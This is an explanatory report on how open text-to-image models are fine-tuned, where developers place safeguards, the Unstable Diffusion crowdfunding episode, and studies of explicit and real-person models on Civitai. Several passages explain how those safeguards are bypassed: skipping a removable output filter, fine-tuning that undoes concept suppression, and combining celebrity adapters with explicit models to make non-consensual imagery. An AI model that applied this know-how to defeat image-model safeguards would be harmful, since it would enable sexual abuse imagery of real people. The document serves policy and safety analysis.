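# Fine-tuned open image generators for explicit and extremist content, and the control of derivative models

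## How an open image generator is fine-tuned, and where its safeguards sit

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Publishing weights became common with Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and Black Forest Labs has since done the same with its FLUX models. People use open weights for illustration, advertising, research and hobby art. Some also use them to make pictures that the developers tried to exclude: pornography, sexual images of real people who did not consent, sexual images of children, and extremist propaganda.

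People who generate explicit or extremist images often use a modified copy of an open model. They can make one by fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of images. A person who has the model's weights can do this without the developer's knowledge. The original is called the base model, and the modified copy is called a derivative model. How much control anyone keeps over derivatives depends first on how easy they are to make, and then on where the developer put safeguards before releasing the base model.

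### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the design that Stable Diffusion follows. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into a picture and has a neural network predict the noise. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and work back to a picture.

Earlier diffusion models did this on the pixels themselves, and training a powerful one could take 150 to 1,000 days of work by a single graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues put an autoencoder in front, a pair of networks of which one compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and the other expands it again. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the expensive part of the work happens there. Generation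 then runs as follows:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors.
2. The program fills a latent grid with random noise.
3. The denoising network (in Stable Diffusion a type called a U-Net) predicts the noise in the grid. At several of its layers a mechanism called cross-attention mixes in the prompt's vectors, so the prediction depends on the words.
4. A component called the scheduler removes part of the predicted noise, and the program goes back to step 3, usually a few dozen times.
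5. The autoencoder's second half expands the cleaned grid into a full picture.

Training adjusts the network to make one quantity small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. The formula works the same way on any captioned pictures, whatever they show, so a developer cannot release a model that people can train further on landscapes but not on other subjects.

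Downloading open weights gives the user a folder of components. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lists the typical ones as a text encoder, a U-Net, an autoencoder and a scheduler. The folder does not include the training images. In the first Stable Diffusion family, the text encoder was a frozen copy of an existing network called CLIP, according to the model card for *stable diffusion v1 3* from CompVis, the Munich research group where the design originated. Newer models differ in structure. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, has 32 billion parameters and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, but it also starts from noise and a prompt.

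### Four ways to change a downloaded model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe it as updating the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as $\Phi_0$. For example, a user who wants better images of livestock would continue training the model on pictures of cows (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand*). The result is a second model as large as the first, and training it requires a machine with enough memory for all the weights and the extra values needed to update them.

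Personalisation trains a model to depict a single subject. The best-known method, *DreamBooth* (2022), links a handful of pictures of the subject to an invented identifier. According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), the captions pair that identifier with the name of the subject's class, such as "dog". The model already has a great deal of general information about dogs, and it learns to link the new word to this particular dog. It can then place the dog in scenes that nobody photographed. The method works equally well for a person's face.

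Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets much of the effect of full fine-tuning from far fewer numbers. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Since $B$ starts as all zeros, the adapted model is at first exactly equivalent to the base and moves away from it gradually. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires has far fewer independent directions than a full matrix can have. In their tests on the language model GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288.

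Stable Diffusion's U-Net contains matrices of 1,280 by 1,280, each with 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 numbers each, or 40,960 together, which is 2.5% of the original. For a square matrix the share is $2r/d$, so halving the rank halves the file. Rank 16 is a realistic example. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. Of those with a readable rank, 47.4% had rank 16, and almost nine in ten had rank 32 or lower.

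Training an adapter takes less memory than training the whole model because the computer doesn't have to track updates for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory required from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions took up about 354 gigabytes in all instead of 35 terabytes. An image adapter is typically a few megabytes, about the size of a phone photograph. It works only with its base model, which people who trade adapters already have. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 68.7% of adapters with a known base were for FLUX and 18.5% were for SDXL, the 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, or its descendants.

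An adapter is easy to combine with a model or with another adapter because its correction is added to the weights. A user can add $BA$ to $W$ and save the result as an ordinary-looking model, subtract it again, or stack two adapters as $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. Two corrections may interfere with each other, but trying a combination takes little effort. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis of paid requests on the model-sharing site Civitai, notes a consequence for governance: a person who commissions an adapter gets a reusable tool that can keep circulating long after the original request.

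Merging requires no training. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) defines it as combining, with little computation, models that share an architecture and a common starting point. For example, merging a "lego style" model with a "cute cat" model can produce cats made of Lego. The simplest method is to average the models' weights. In *Diffusion Soup* (2024), Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on nine categories of pictures, such as animals, food and vehicles, and averaged the nine sets of weights. The averaged model scored 0.45 on Image Reward, an automatic estimate of how much people would like a picture, compared with 0.30 for the unchanged base model and 0.34 for a single model trained on all nine categories.

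According to Biggs and colleagues, averaging works because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from the shared base. A network's output is not a simple function of its weights, but over so short a distance it changes almost in proportion to them, so an average of weights comes close to an average of outputs. They can also remove one component from a merge by subtraction if they have its weights and know its proportion. Someone who downloads a finished merge from a stranger will often have neither, and so has no direct way to separate its components.

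### Where a developer can put a safeguard

A developer that intends to publish weights can act on the training data, the weights, the software around the model, and the terms of use. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card describes measures in all four places, so the model is a good example for examining who controls each measure after the download.

Before training, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual images, and it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that a model can reproduce harmful features from its training images or combine elements of lawful images into an unlawful one, so it helps to remove material the model could use in either way. People who download the model can't change what it was originally trained on, but they choose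 the images for any further training, and Africa and colleagues note that harmful fine-tuning can bring back what data curation left out.

The second place for safeguards is the weights themselves. Black Forest Labs put FLUX.2 through several rounds of additional training to suppress certain concepts, then hired the testing firm Cinder to attack the results with nearly 4,000 prompts for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without consent. The suppression cut successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models showed less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. These results matter for the many users who run a model unmodified, but they describe only the model as released. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure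 resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. It predicts that undoing the suppression will take more skill, data and computing power than with rival models. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and may undo the suppression without meaning to. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) examines how suppressed concepts re-emerge when users fine-tune on innocent material, such as Pokémon pictures and non-explicit anime drawings.

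Stable Diffusion came with an output filter built into the software around the model. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), the filter uses CLIP's image encoder to turn each finished picture into a vector, then measures how closely the vector's direction matches that of each of 17 fixed vectors. Each fixed vector represents a sensitive concept, and the filter flags the picture if any match is too close. The developers published the vectors without saying which concepts they represent, so outsiders cannot tell directly what the filter covers. The generator also works without the filter. In the download of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the filter has its own folder and weights file (1.22 gigabytes in the full-precision version), separate from the network that makes the pictures. Whoever runs the program decides whether to run the filter, so Hawkins and colleagues judge such filters often ineffective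 for open models.

Makers of derivative models have put controls in the same place. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of SDXL, fine-tuned for anime illustration, that sometimes produced provocative pictures unasked. The team kept the provocative labels on the relevant images throughout training, so that the model would firmly associate such content with those words and users could avoid it by steering away from them. This protects users from unexpected provocative images but does not stop a user who wants them.

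The terms of use give the developer its only formal control. Users of FLUX.2 [dev] must share contact details and accept a non-commercial licence that prohibits unlawful content and requires them to use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs says it may check known deployers at random and send takedown requests, but it has to find deployers first, and Hugging Face's page for the model showed 223,253 downloads in a single month. The company released the smallest models in the family, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what users may generate. The company says the lightweight [klein] models are the most likely to spread widely on people's own machines, although they also showed the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests.

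### What a company keeps when it hosts the model

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish open from closed models by how users access them. With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's website or programming interface and the user never holds the weights, so the developer controls all four places where safeguards sit. Black Forest Labs offers both kinds of model. It hosts FLUX.2 [pro], where it filters prompts, uploaded pictures and results, and can ban customers. For the open FLUX.2 [dev], it supplies filters and requires others to use them. If testers find a weakness in the hosted model, the company can correct it for everyone at once, but it concedes that it cannot fully withdraw all copies of an open model.

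Test results from a hosted system give an idea of how much protection the outer layers provide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, since followed by a card for version 2.6, describes a check that refuses some requests before they reach the generator, a monitor that examines the prompt and any uploaded picture, and an inspection of the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to provoke violations. For sexual content, the checks around the generator blocked 89.1% of attempts, 10.4% produced an acceptable picture, and 0.52% produced a violating picture that got through. For hateful content, the proportions were nearly reversed, with 87.7% producing acceptable pictures and 11.9% blocked. Some requests were blocked before the generator had drawn anything, so the figures do not measure what it would have drawn without the checks. They do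 indicate that OpenAI relies heavily on software it runs itself to block sexual imagery, whereas an open release leaves that layer under the user's control.

### Why niche collections suit fine-tuning

A derivative model for a whole genre, rather than one subject, requires many captioned pictures. Captions are the hard part because somebody has to write them, but communities of enthusiasts have often done so for years, for their own purposes. The standard example is Danbooru, an anime image site running since May 2005, whose users label pictures in a shared, wiki-style system. Park and colleagues put the collection at over eight million images, with tags for the characters, the scene, the artist and the work a character comes from. They trained the first version of Illustrious on 7.5 million pictures and a later one on 20 million, and list other anime derivatives of SDXL that used between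 2.1 and 8.4 million.

Such material is narrow, so the training has to cover only a limited range of subjects and drawing styles. It is also consistent, because thousands of people apply the same word to the same visual feature. That pairing recurs throughout training, which makes the caption $y$ in the formula above especially useful. A random sample of the web lacks this consistency, since the text beside a picture may be a joke or a file name.

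Park and colleagues describe several defects in community-tagged data. "Doctor" is both a profession and the name of a character, and the first Illustrious model confused the two. Many pictures have hardly any tags, and female characters far outnumber male ones. The model could draw a sword or stained glass on request but had trouble with a character covering a wound with the left hand, because too few pictures showed it. Although enthusiasts' labels save a great deal of labour, the team still had to remove unfocused tags, add synthetic images and eventually write fuller captions.

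Derivatives of this size also serve as base models for further fine-tuning. *AnimeDL-2M* (2025), a dataset for detecting AI-made anime pictures, drew on 9,071 anime generators after leaving out realistic and highly explicit ones. It sorted them by base model into 14 categories, including Illustrious, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. An adapter made for Illustrious is two steps removed from the company that released SDXL. People can use the content rating in Danbooru's tags either to exclude explicit pictures or to select them.

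## Unstable Diffusion: a community builds its own dataset for explicit images

When Stable Diffusion came out, anime fans already had large, well-captioned image collections to train on, but people who wanted realistic pornography did not. In the autumn of 2022, a group called Unstable Diffusion set out to build a collection for them. Most of the episode took place between August and December 2022, with models that are now several generations old. People objected to the project for quite different reasons, only some of which concerned where the pictures came from.

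### A model that drew bodies badly

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Two days later Reddit banned three forums dedicated to explicit pictures made with it, presumably because users were posting fake nudes of famous women. Unstable Diffusion formed on Reddit within weeks of the release and then moved to Discord, a chat service where groups run their own servers. Plisio's *Unstable Diffusion AI* (2026), a guide on a company blog, puts the server at 50,000 members in November 2022 and roughly 97,000 in December. By April 2024 it had more than 400,000, according to the novelist Ned Beauman in *Synthetic Horrors* (2024).

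Members posted pictures and traded advice on improving them. In *Unstable Diffusion*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta (2022) pointed out that a generator is easier to use when it runs as a chatbot inside a busy community, and that users get better results faster by commenting on each other's attempts. Gupta worked from discussions on Reddit and had not examined the server.

Many of the members' images were grotesque. One section of the server, which gave Beauman's essay its title, held the worst failures, such as arms with several extra joints and a rider fused with her motorcycle. One member estimated that only about one picture in ten had no gross errors. In a 2025 blog post, the software company PromptLayer attributes the problem to the small share of explicit images in the base model's training data. It also reports that volunteers collected and labelled explicit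 pictures to fix this, 30 million of them by the group's account, though a vendor's blog post is weak evidence for that number.

### Image boards had already done the labelling

Hobbyists who wanted drawn pictures moved faster. An early version of Waifu Diffusion, an anime derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, used 56,000 captioned images from the anime board Danbooru. According to Replicate's *waifu-diffusion* page, the developers took a random sample and kept the pictures that were automatically rated as attractive. Version 1.3, released in October 2022, used 680,000 images. In *Waifu Diffusion 1.3 Release Notes*, its developer, harubaru, reported about ten days of training and some $3,100 in computing costs. harubaru also thanked the image board for its tagging, without which the data would have been prohibitively expensive to acquire. The board had asked to stay anonymous because of sentiment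 about AI pictures.

Other fan communities did the same with their own boards. Pony Diffusion started from an early version of Waifu Diffusion, itself a derivative model, and was trained on about 80,000 highly rated pictures from Derpibooru, a board for pony art (PromptLayer's *pony-diffusion*). Hugging Face's *E621 Rising* page describes a larger furry model, which learned 5,356 tags from 450,000 images and comes with a joking guarantee of explicit output. It is slightly later than the others, since it is based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Stability AI released in December 2022. The company had begun to filter explicit pictures out of the training data for that family of models. The page gives no measurements, but the model's existence suggests that a tagged board could supply the kind of pictures the filter had removed.

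These boards were useful for explicit models because they allowed pornography and required uploaders to rate it. *Danbooru2021*, a public snapshot of Danbooru for machine learning, contains over 4.9 million images and 162 million tags. About 10% of the images, or nearly half a million tagged drawings, are rated "explicit", and another 15% are rated "questionable". Unstable Diffusion's volunteers were trying to build an equivalent dataset of photographs in months instead of years.

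The snapshot's compiler had permission from Danbooru's operators. The operators could give permission for their database, but it is much less clear that they could do so for the artists, because users of such boards upload work and record the address where it first appeared. The models also relied on the labour of taggers. In the notes, harubaru thanks them without suggesting that anyone had asked their permission.

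### The Kickstarter campaign

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022, only about three months after the first version (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*). *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) reports that the company had rigorously filtered the new model's training data for pornography. Unstable Diffusion opened a Kickstarter campaign in December and complained in its pitch that the last company to release open models had given in to investors and published a "heavily neutered" version. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project* observes that the group worded its aims carefully. It promised a model that would "better handle human anatomy" (quoted by CBR) but didn't explain why that mattered.

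GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* quotes the group's statement that with $25,000 it could train on 75 million images. These would be split into three parts of about 25 million each: anime and cosplay pictures, artwork from the portfolio sites ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, and photographs. The anime and cosplay part alone would have been five times the size of the Danbooru snapshot.

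Waifu Diffusion's developer paid $3,100 to train the model on 680,000 pictures, showing it each one ten times. At that price, a single pass through 75 million pictures would have cost about $34,000. By this rough comparison, the $25,000 budget was in the right range for a light fine-tuning of an existing model, but left nothing to pay artists or photographers.

DeviantArt had marked its members' work as off limits to AI datasets only a month earlier. Its announcement, *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, described a "noai" label that the site now applied by default. The label works only if the operator of a scraper chooses to respect it. The campaign still listed DeviantArt as a source.

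Artists quickly objected to the Kickstarter campaign. On 10 December the illustrator Karla Ortiz publicly asked Kickstarter whether it would host a project whose premise was potentially non-consensual pornography and whose selling point was taking from artists such as Greg Rutkowski (post reproduced in Game World Observer, 2022). The next day the cartoonist Sarah Andersen wrote that the platform was enabling "blatant theft" and paying for a tool that could create abusive content (Kotaku Australia). By then the campaign had passed its goal. It reached $56,177 from 867 backers before Kickstarter suspended it around 21 December.

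Kickstarter never gave a specific reason for suspending the campaign. A backer who posts as darjr copied the company's message to a games forum (darjr, in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*). In it, Kickstarter cancelled the backer's pledge and declined to comment further. It listed its general grounds for suspending projects, including misrepresentation, breaking the spirit of its rules and unresolved intellectual property disputes. The group received nothing from the campaign because Kickstarter had not yet charged anyone.

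Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, explained the company's thinking in a statement published at the same time, *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software and AI Art*. He asked whether such projects copy an artist's work, and whether they exploit a community or put anyone at risk of harm. The first question covered cases with no straightforward copyright claim, where other people's images were in the training data without their knowledge or consent. Taylor did not mention pornography in either question. Kotaku read the passage on harm as an answer to the criticism of Unstable Diffusion in particular, which is plausible given the timing.

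The group lost a payment channel when Kickstarter suspended its campaign, but it kept its Discord server, and its members already had the weights of Stable Diffusion. That night, the group announced that supporters could give money through its own website. PromptLayer reports that the group had raised about $26,000 this way by the middle of 2023, a little less than half of what backers had pledged on Kickstarter.

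### What the makers claimed

In the same announcement, Unstable Diffusion said it was defending "the freedom to create" against artists who, it claimed, were lobbying to make all AI art illegal. That was a poor description of critics such as Ortiz and Andersen, who had asked a company to stop funding one project because of concerns about consent and abuse.

A better defense of the group is that the companies behind hosted generators forbade much that adults may lawfully draw, photograph and look at. Beauman notes that OpenAI's rules for DALL-E, its image generator at the time, excluded sexual acts and even bodily fluids, so an open model was the main alternative for anyone who wanted to make erotic pictures of invented people. Beauman also found that most images on the server were formulaic, though some seemed to show gender in fresh ways. If a picture depicts nobody real and only adults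 see it, it's hard to say whom the picture itself harms, so any complaint has to concern how the model was made or what else it can do.

An Unstable Diffusion administrator told TechCrunch that the group's Discord server was an "ethical" space with rules about requests for named individuals, GAMINGbible reports. The campaign's guidelines said the group planned to exclude all children from its datasets to rule out abuse through its API, the interface other programs would use to access its hosted model.

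Both promises depended on the group running the service, but the campaign had also promised open models. Leaving children out of the new dataset would not have removed what Stable Diffusion had already learned from ordinary pictures of them. The licence offered little more protection. Waifu Diffusion 1.3's licence forbids deliberately making illegal or harmful content and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions (Hugging Face's *Waifu Diffusion v1.3*). These terms, like those of FLUX.2 [dev], are hard to enforce against people who run the model at home.

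### Objections to the data

The artists' complaint about theft concerns training data, and it would apply equally to a model that drew only landscapes. Anime artists had been making it since the summer. In August 2022 the Japanese company Radius5 launched Mimic, which let artists train a generator on their own drawings, and froze it within a day because users were uploading other people's work. In October a former game developer trained a model on the work of the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi, days after Kim's death. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) describes both cases and the anger at NovelAI, a storytelling company that launched an anime image generator on 3 October amid rumours that it copied illustrations from the web.

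The law gave these artists less than they wanted. Japan amended its copyright act in 2018 to let developers train on copyrighted material from the internet without permission. Lawyers told Nieman Lab that artists would have a claim mainly where an output was identical or very close to a training picture, which is more likely when a model learns from one artist alone. The artist Haruka Fukui proposed a simpler rule, that the use should stop if the artist refuses. Kickstarter's first question is closer to Fukui's rule than to the Japanese statute, since it covers consent even where no one has a clear legal claim. In the United States, three artists, including Ortiz and Andersen, filed a class action early in 2023 against the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, arguing that the artists had not consented to the training (Fortune (2023)).

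NovelAI used copyright to protect its own product. Someone had broken into its systems, and copies of its weights were circulating. On 12 November 2022, its owner, Anlatan, complained to Google about files and a notebook that distributed them, according to notices collected on a user's Hugging Face page, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*.

### What licensing would not have settled

If Unstable Diffusion had bought a licence for each of its 75 million images, it would not have faced the charge of theft or most of Kickstarter's first question. Licensing would also have reduced Gupta's worry about association. Users had found that adding certain artists' names to an explicit prompt improved the result, which tied those artists to work they would never have made. Licensing would at least have let them refuse. It would not have stopped a user from later training a model on an unlicensed artist's work,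 as Kim Jung Gi's admirer did.

A copyright licence for the photographs doesn't establish that the people in them consented to this use. The photographer usually owns the copyright, and the person pictured may have agreed to a portrait, or to one pornographic shoot, without agreeing to help train a model that generates naked bodies for anyone who asks. This is also an objection to the data, and meeting it would require the consent of the people depicted.

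Licensing the training images does little to prevent sexual images of real people, because that harm comes from the model's outputs. A model trained only on images of willing adults still learns what bodies look like, and a user can then personalise it with a particular face. Gupta described how the people shown have to keep denying plausible pictures and have little recourse. Platforms can block known images by their digital fingerprints, but this helps little because every new picture has a new fingerprint.

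Later evidence supports that fear. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the explicit fine-tuned models that users shared on an anonymous message board and found that 864 of them, or 59.6%, were adapters that each depicted one identifiable person, most often a female celebrity. These users had gathered to make such images, so the share among everyone who uses explicit models is probably lower. Still, the finding shows how readily people combine a model's general ability to draw naked bodies with a specific person's likeness. The source of the pictures used to train that general ability makes no difference to the person depicted.

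Artists would also still have feared for their income. Fukui expected demand for illustration to fall, and a cheap generator competes with illustrators whether or not its makers paid for the training pictures.

Kickstarter replaced its provisional statement with an AI policy on transparency, credit and consent, which took effect on 29 August 2023 (*Introducing Our AI Policy*, 2023). Unstable Diffusion became a business and in 2026 was selling subscriptions to its own fine-tuned models, according to Plisio. By then, much of the making and sharing of derivative models had moved to Civitai, a marketplace that opened in November 2022. It held over 230,000 models by January 2025, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025).

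## Civitai: what people make, request and download

Civitai's founder, an Idaho developer named Maier, told Goldman in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that it started as a "passion project" for people who shared models based on Stable Diffusion. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that by November 2024 it had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Much of what Unstable Diffusion's members did on their own server happens on Civitai's public pages, so researchers can count uploads and downloads and see what people will pay for. Civitai permits pornography of invented adults, which is lawful in many countries. The counts are easy to misread because researchers have often put this pornography in the same category as sexual images of real people who never agreed to them.

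### Model pages, Buzz and bounties

Every model on Civitai has its own page, where the uploader describes it, adds tags such as "anime" or "woman", and posts example images, often with the prompts that produced them. Other users can download the model, rate it, comment on it, follow its creator, and generate images on the site. Creators can link their profiles to outside services such as Patreon, where fans pay them directly. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the site to a social network. It reports that uploaders allowed others to make further derivatives of 85% of models and did not ask for credit on 80%.

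Users reward each other with Buzz, a virtual currency that costs $1 per 1,000. They can tip a creator or, since autumn 2023, post a bounty, which is a paid request. The requester writes a title and description, usually adds example images, and sets a deadline. Other users submit entries, and the requester pays one or more winners.

Civitai gives each image one of five ratings, loosely modelled on film ratings. PG covers harmless images, PG-13 covers revealing clothes and light gore, R covers partial nudity and graphic violence, X covers graphic nudity, and XXX covers overtly sexual or disturbing images. A high rating therefore doesn't always mean that an image is pornographic. An image gets the same rating whether the person in it is real or invented.

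### A rule about pictures, not models

Civitai's written rules did treat real people differently. Until the company banned models of real people in May 2025, its policy prohibited portraying them "in any mature or suggestive context" and let them request removal of their likeness. Users could still upload a model of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a loophole because a model of an actress complied with the policy as long as the example images on its page were not sexual, even if people could download the file and make sexual images with it.

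Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), had already pointed out that users could easily defeat the rule's purpose by combining the site's models of celebrities with its models for pornography. They also describe an investigation by journalists, which found that the makers of many of the pornographic models had trained them without consent on pictures from Reddit communities, including some where amateurs posted photographs of themselves.

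Civitai had more control over pictures that users generated on its site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generation, added a filter to everything its service produced. A Civitai community manager called the filter "very conservative" and expected it to block harmless pictures too.

Civitai banned all photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model openly designed to make them. They take this as a sign of good enforcement, though anyone uploading such a model would have had a strong reason to disguise it.

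### Four ways of labelling the same site

Four research teams studied Civitai before the ban. Each had its own way of deciding what counted as sexual and which models depicted real people.

| Study | Data | Test for sexual content | Test for real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 87,042 models and 2.7 million images, to December 2023 | Civitai's flags; themes of the commonest tags | Civitai's flag; themes of tags; names in descriptions |
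| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity"; 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face, to December 2024 | Tags and model names | The "Celebrity" tag; hand labelling of the second set |
| Wagner and Cetinic | 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, to January 2025 | Civitai's image ratings | Civitai's "person of interest" flag |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 bounties, October 2023 to January 2025 | Ratings of example images; a language model for the rest | A language model, then a human check |

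Most of these labels come from Civitai or the uploaders, so the four teams' similar numbers are weaker confirmation than if each team had examined the models independently.

### Explicit models and the standing of their makers

Wei and colleagues got quite different totals depending on how models were labelled. Civitai's own flags marked 8.8% of models as NSFW and 15.5% as depicting a real person. The team then had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common tags into themes and corrected the result by hand. This method classed 17% of models as NSFW and 23.5% as depicting real people. Tags related to NSFW content appeared on 72% of images.

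Models flagged as NSFW averaged 3,843 downloads, compared with 1,156 for other models, and users marked them as favourites about three times as often. Models of real people averaged 582 downloads, compared with 1,539 for the rest. One likely reason is that a model of one person interests only those who want pictures of that person, while a model for a sexual pose can be used with any character. Even so, 582 downloads may mean that hundreds of strangers can make pictures of the person depicted.

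Users made 37% of the NSFW images with models not intended for that purpose, by asking for sexual content in the prompt. If Civitai had deleted every model flagged as NSFW, users could still have made those images.

The team also used the site's follower network to examine whether this work made its creators more prominent. They compared creators who had shared at least three NSFW or deepfake items with those who had not. The first group's median follower count was 1.5 times as high among model uploaders and six times as high among image posters. Model uploaders in the first group also scored 2.6 times higher on betweenness, a measure of how often a user lies on the shortest path between two others.

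This is weaker evidence than it seems that abuse makes creators prominent. Creators had to post at least three things to be in the first group, and people who post more tend to gain followers whatever they post. The group also includes both makers of lawful pornography and makers of models of real people. Explicit models were popular but models of real people were not, so the audience for ordinary adult content may explain much of the difference.

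### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, or about 430 times each. Four in five were LoRAs. The number of new models per month jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

The word "celebrity" is misleading for some of the people depicted. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A fairly small group of 2,804 users uploaded the models. Half of them had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Tips cannot have been much of a motive, since all the models together had earned about $1,500 in Buzz, or about four cents each, though creators may have taken payment elsewhere.

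The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models depict women, comes from its second dataset. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivative models with Stable Diffusion or FLUX in their names, discarded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Just over 2,080 of these depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people appeared to be women. Ghosh and colleagues later applied the percentage to all of the nearly 35,000 models, which nobody had sorted by hand. It is probably about right for them too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted a woman.

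It is much harder to tell how many of the models were used to make NCII. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models, but "nude" on only 0.2% and "nsfw" on 0.1%. Uploaders knew that sexual depictions of real people broke the rules, so they had a reason to keep explicit words off the page. In the hand-labelled set, about one in eight models of real people had a name suggesting sexual content, generally because the subject worked in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found no indication that any of the people depicted, including these performers, had consented.

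Hugging Face's written rule was stricter than Civitai's and prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. The hand-labelled set included almost 200 real-person models from Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 from Civitai. Civitai's larger number may reflect its audience as much as its policy, because Hugging Face serves developers of every kind of model. Still, the models on Hugging Face stayed up despite the rule against them, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the site acted mainly on complaints.

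### What people posted

Wagner and Cetinic found that the NSFW share of images posted to Civitai rose fairly steadily, from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. *Civiverse* (Palmini et al., 2024), which Wagner and Cetinic also worked on, had found 56% in October 2023 and 73% in April 2024.

The 80% figure may overstate the share of pornography. When Wagner and Cetinic compare pictures of men and women, they count everything above PG as NSFW, including people in revealing clothes. If they drew the same line for the two-year trend, the total includes many pictures that a film censor would let teenagers see. Civitai assigned the ratings with automatic classifiers and some manual review, and classifiers of this type wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. This bias matters on Civitai because, in a sample of about 40,600 images, an age and gender classifier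 found 6.2 female figures for every male one. It estimated an average age of 24 for the women and 31 for the men.

Models of real people remained at roughly 15% of all models on Civitai while the share of NSFW images kept climbing. Civitai's flag for real people marked 13,516 models in Wei and colleagues' data from December 2023 and 33,804 adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data thirteen months later, but the total number of models grew by a similar factor. The growth in explicit images therefore can't be used to measure growth in deepfakes, though both increased in absolute terms.

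To find out whom the flagged adapters depicted, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the filenames and used three language models to identify each person's nationality, gender and profession. They kept an entry only if at least two models returned the same name and country and all three returned the same gender, which left 8,243 people. Acting was the most common profession for both sexes, followed by pornography for women and various kinds of public figure for men. The method works only for people the language models were trained on information about, so a classmate or a former partner would not appear in the results.

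Wagner and Cetinic also found sexual terms in the captions used to train the models. Hobbyists who train an adapter often let software write the captions, and adapter files can contain a record of the words used. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning system for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70% of these had captions in the vocabulary of Danbooru, the anime board with many explicit tags, as did 42.6% of the models of real people. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one term from Danbooru's sexual categories. A trainer who uses the software's default setting can therefore bring Danbooru's vocabulary into a model of a real person without choosing to.

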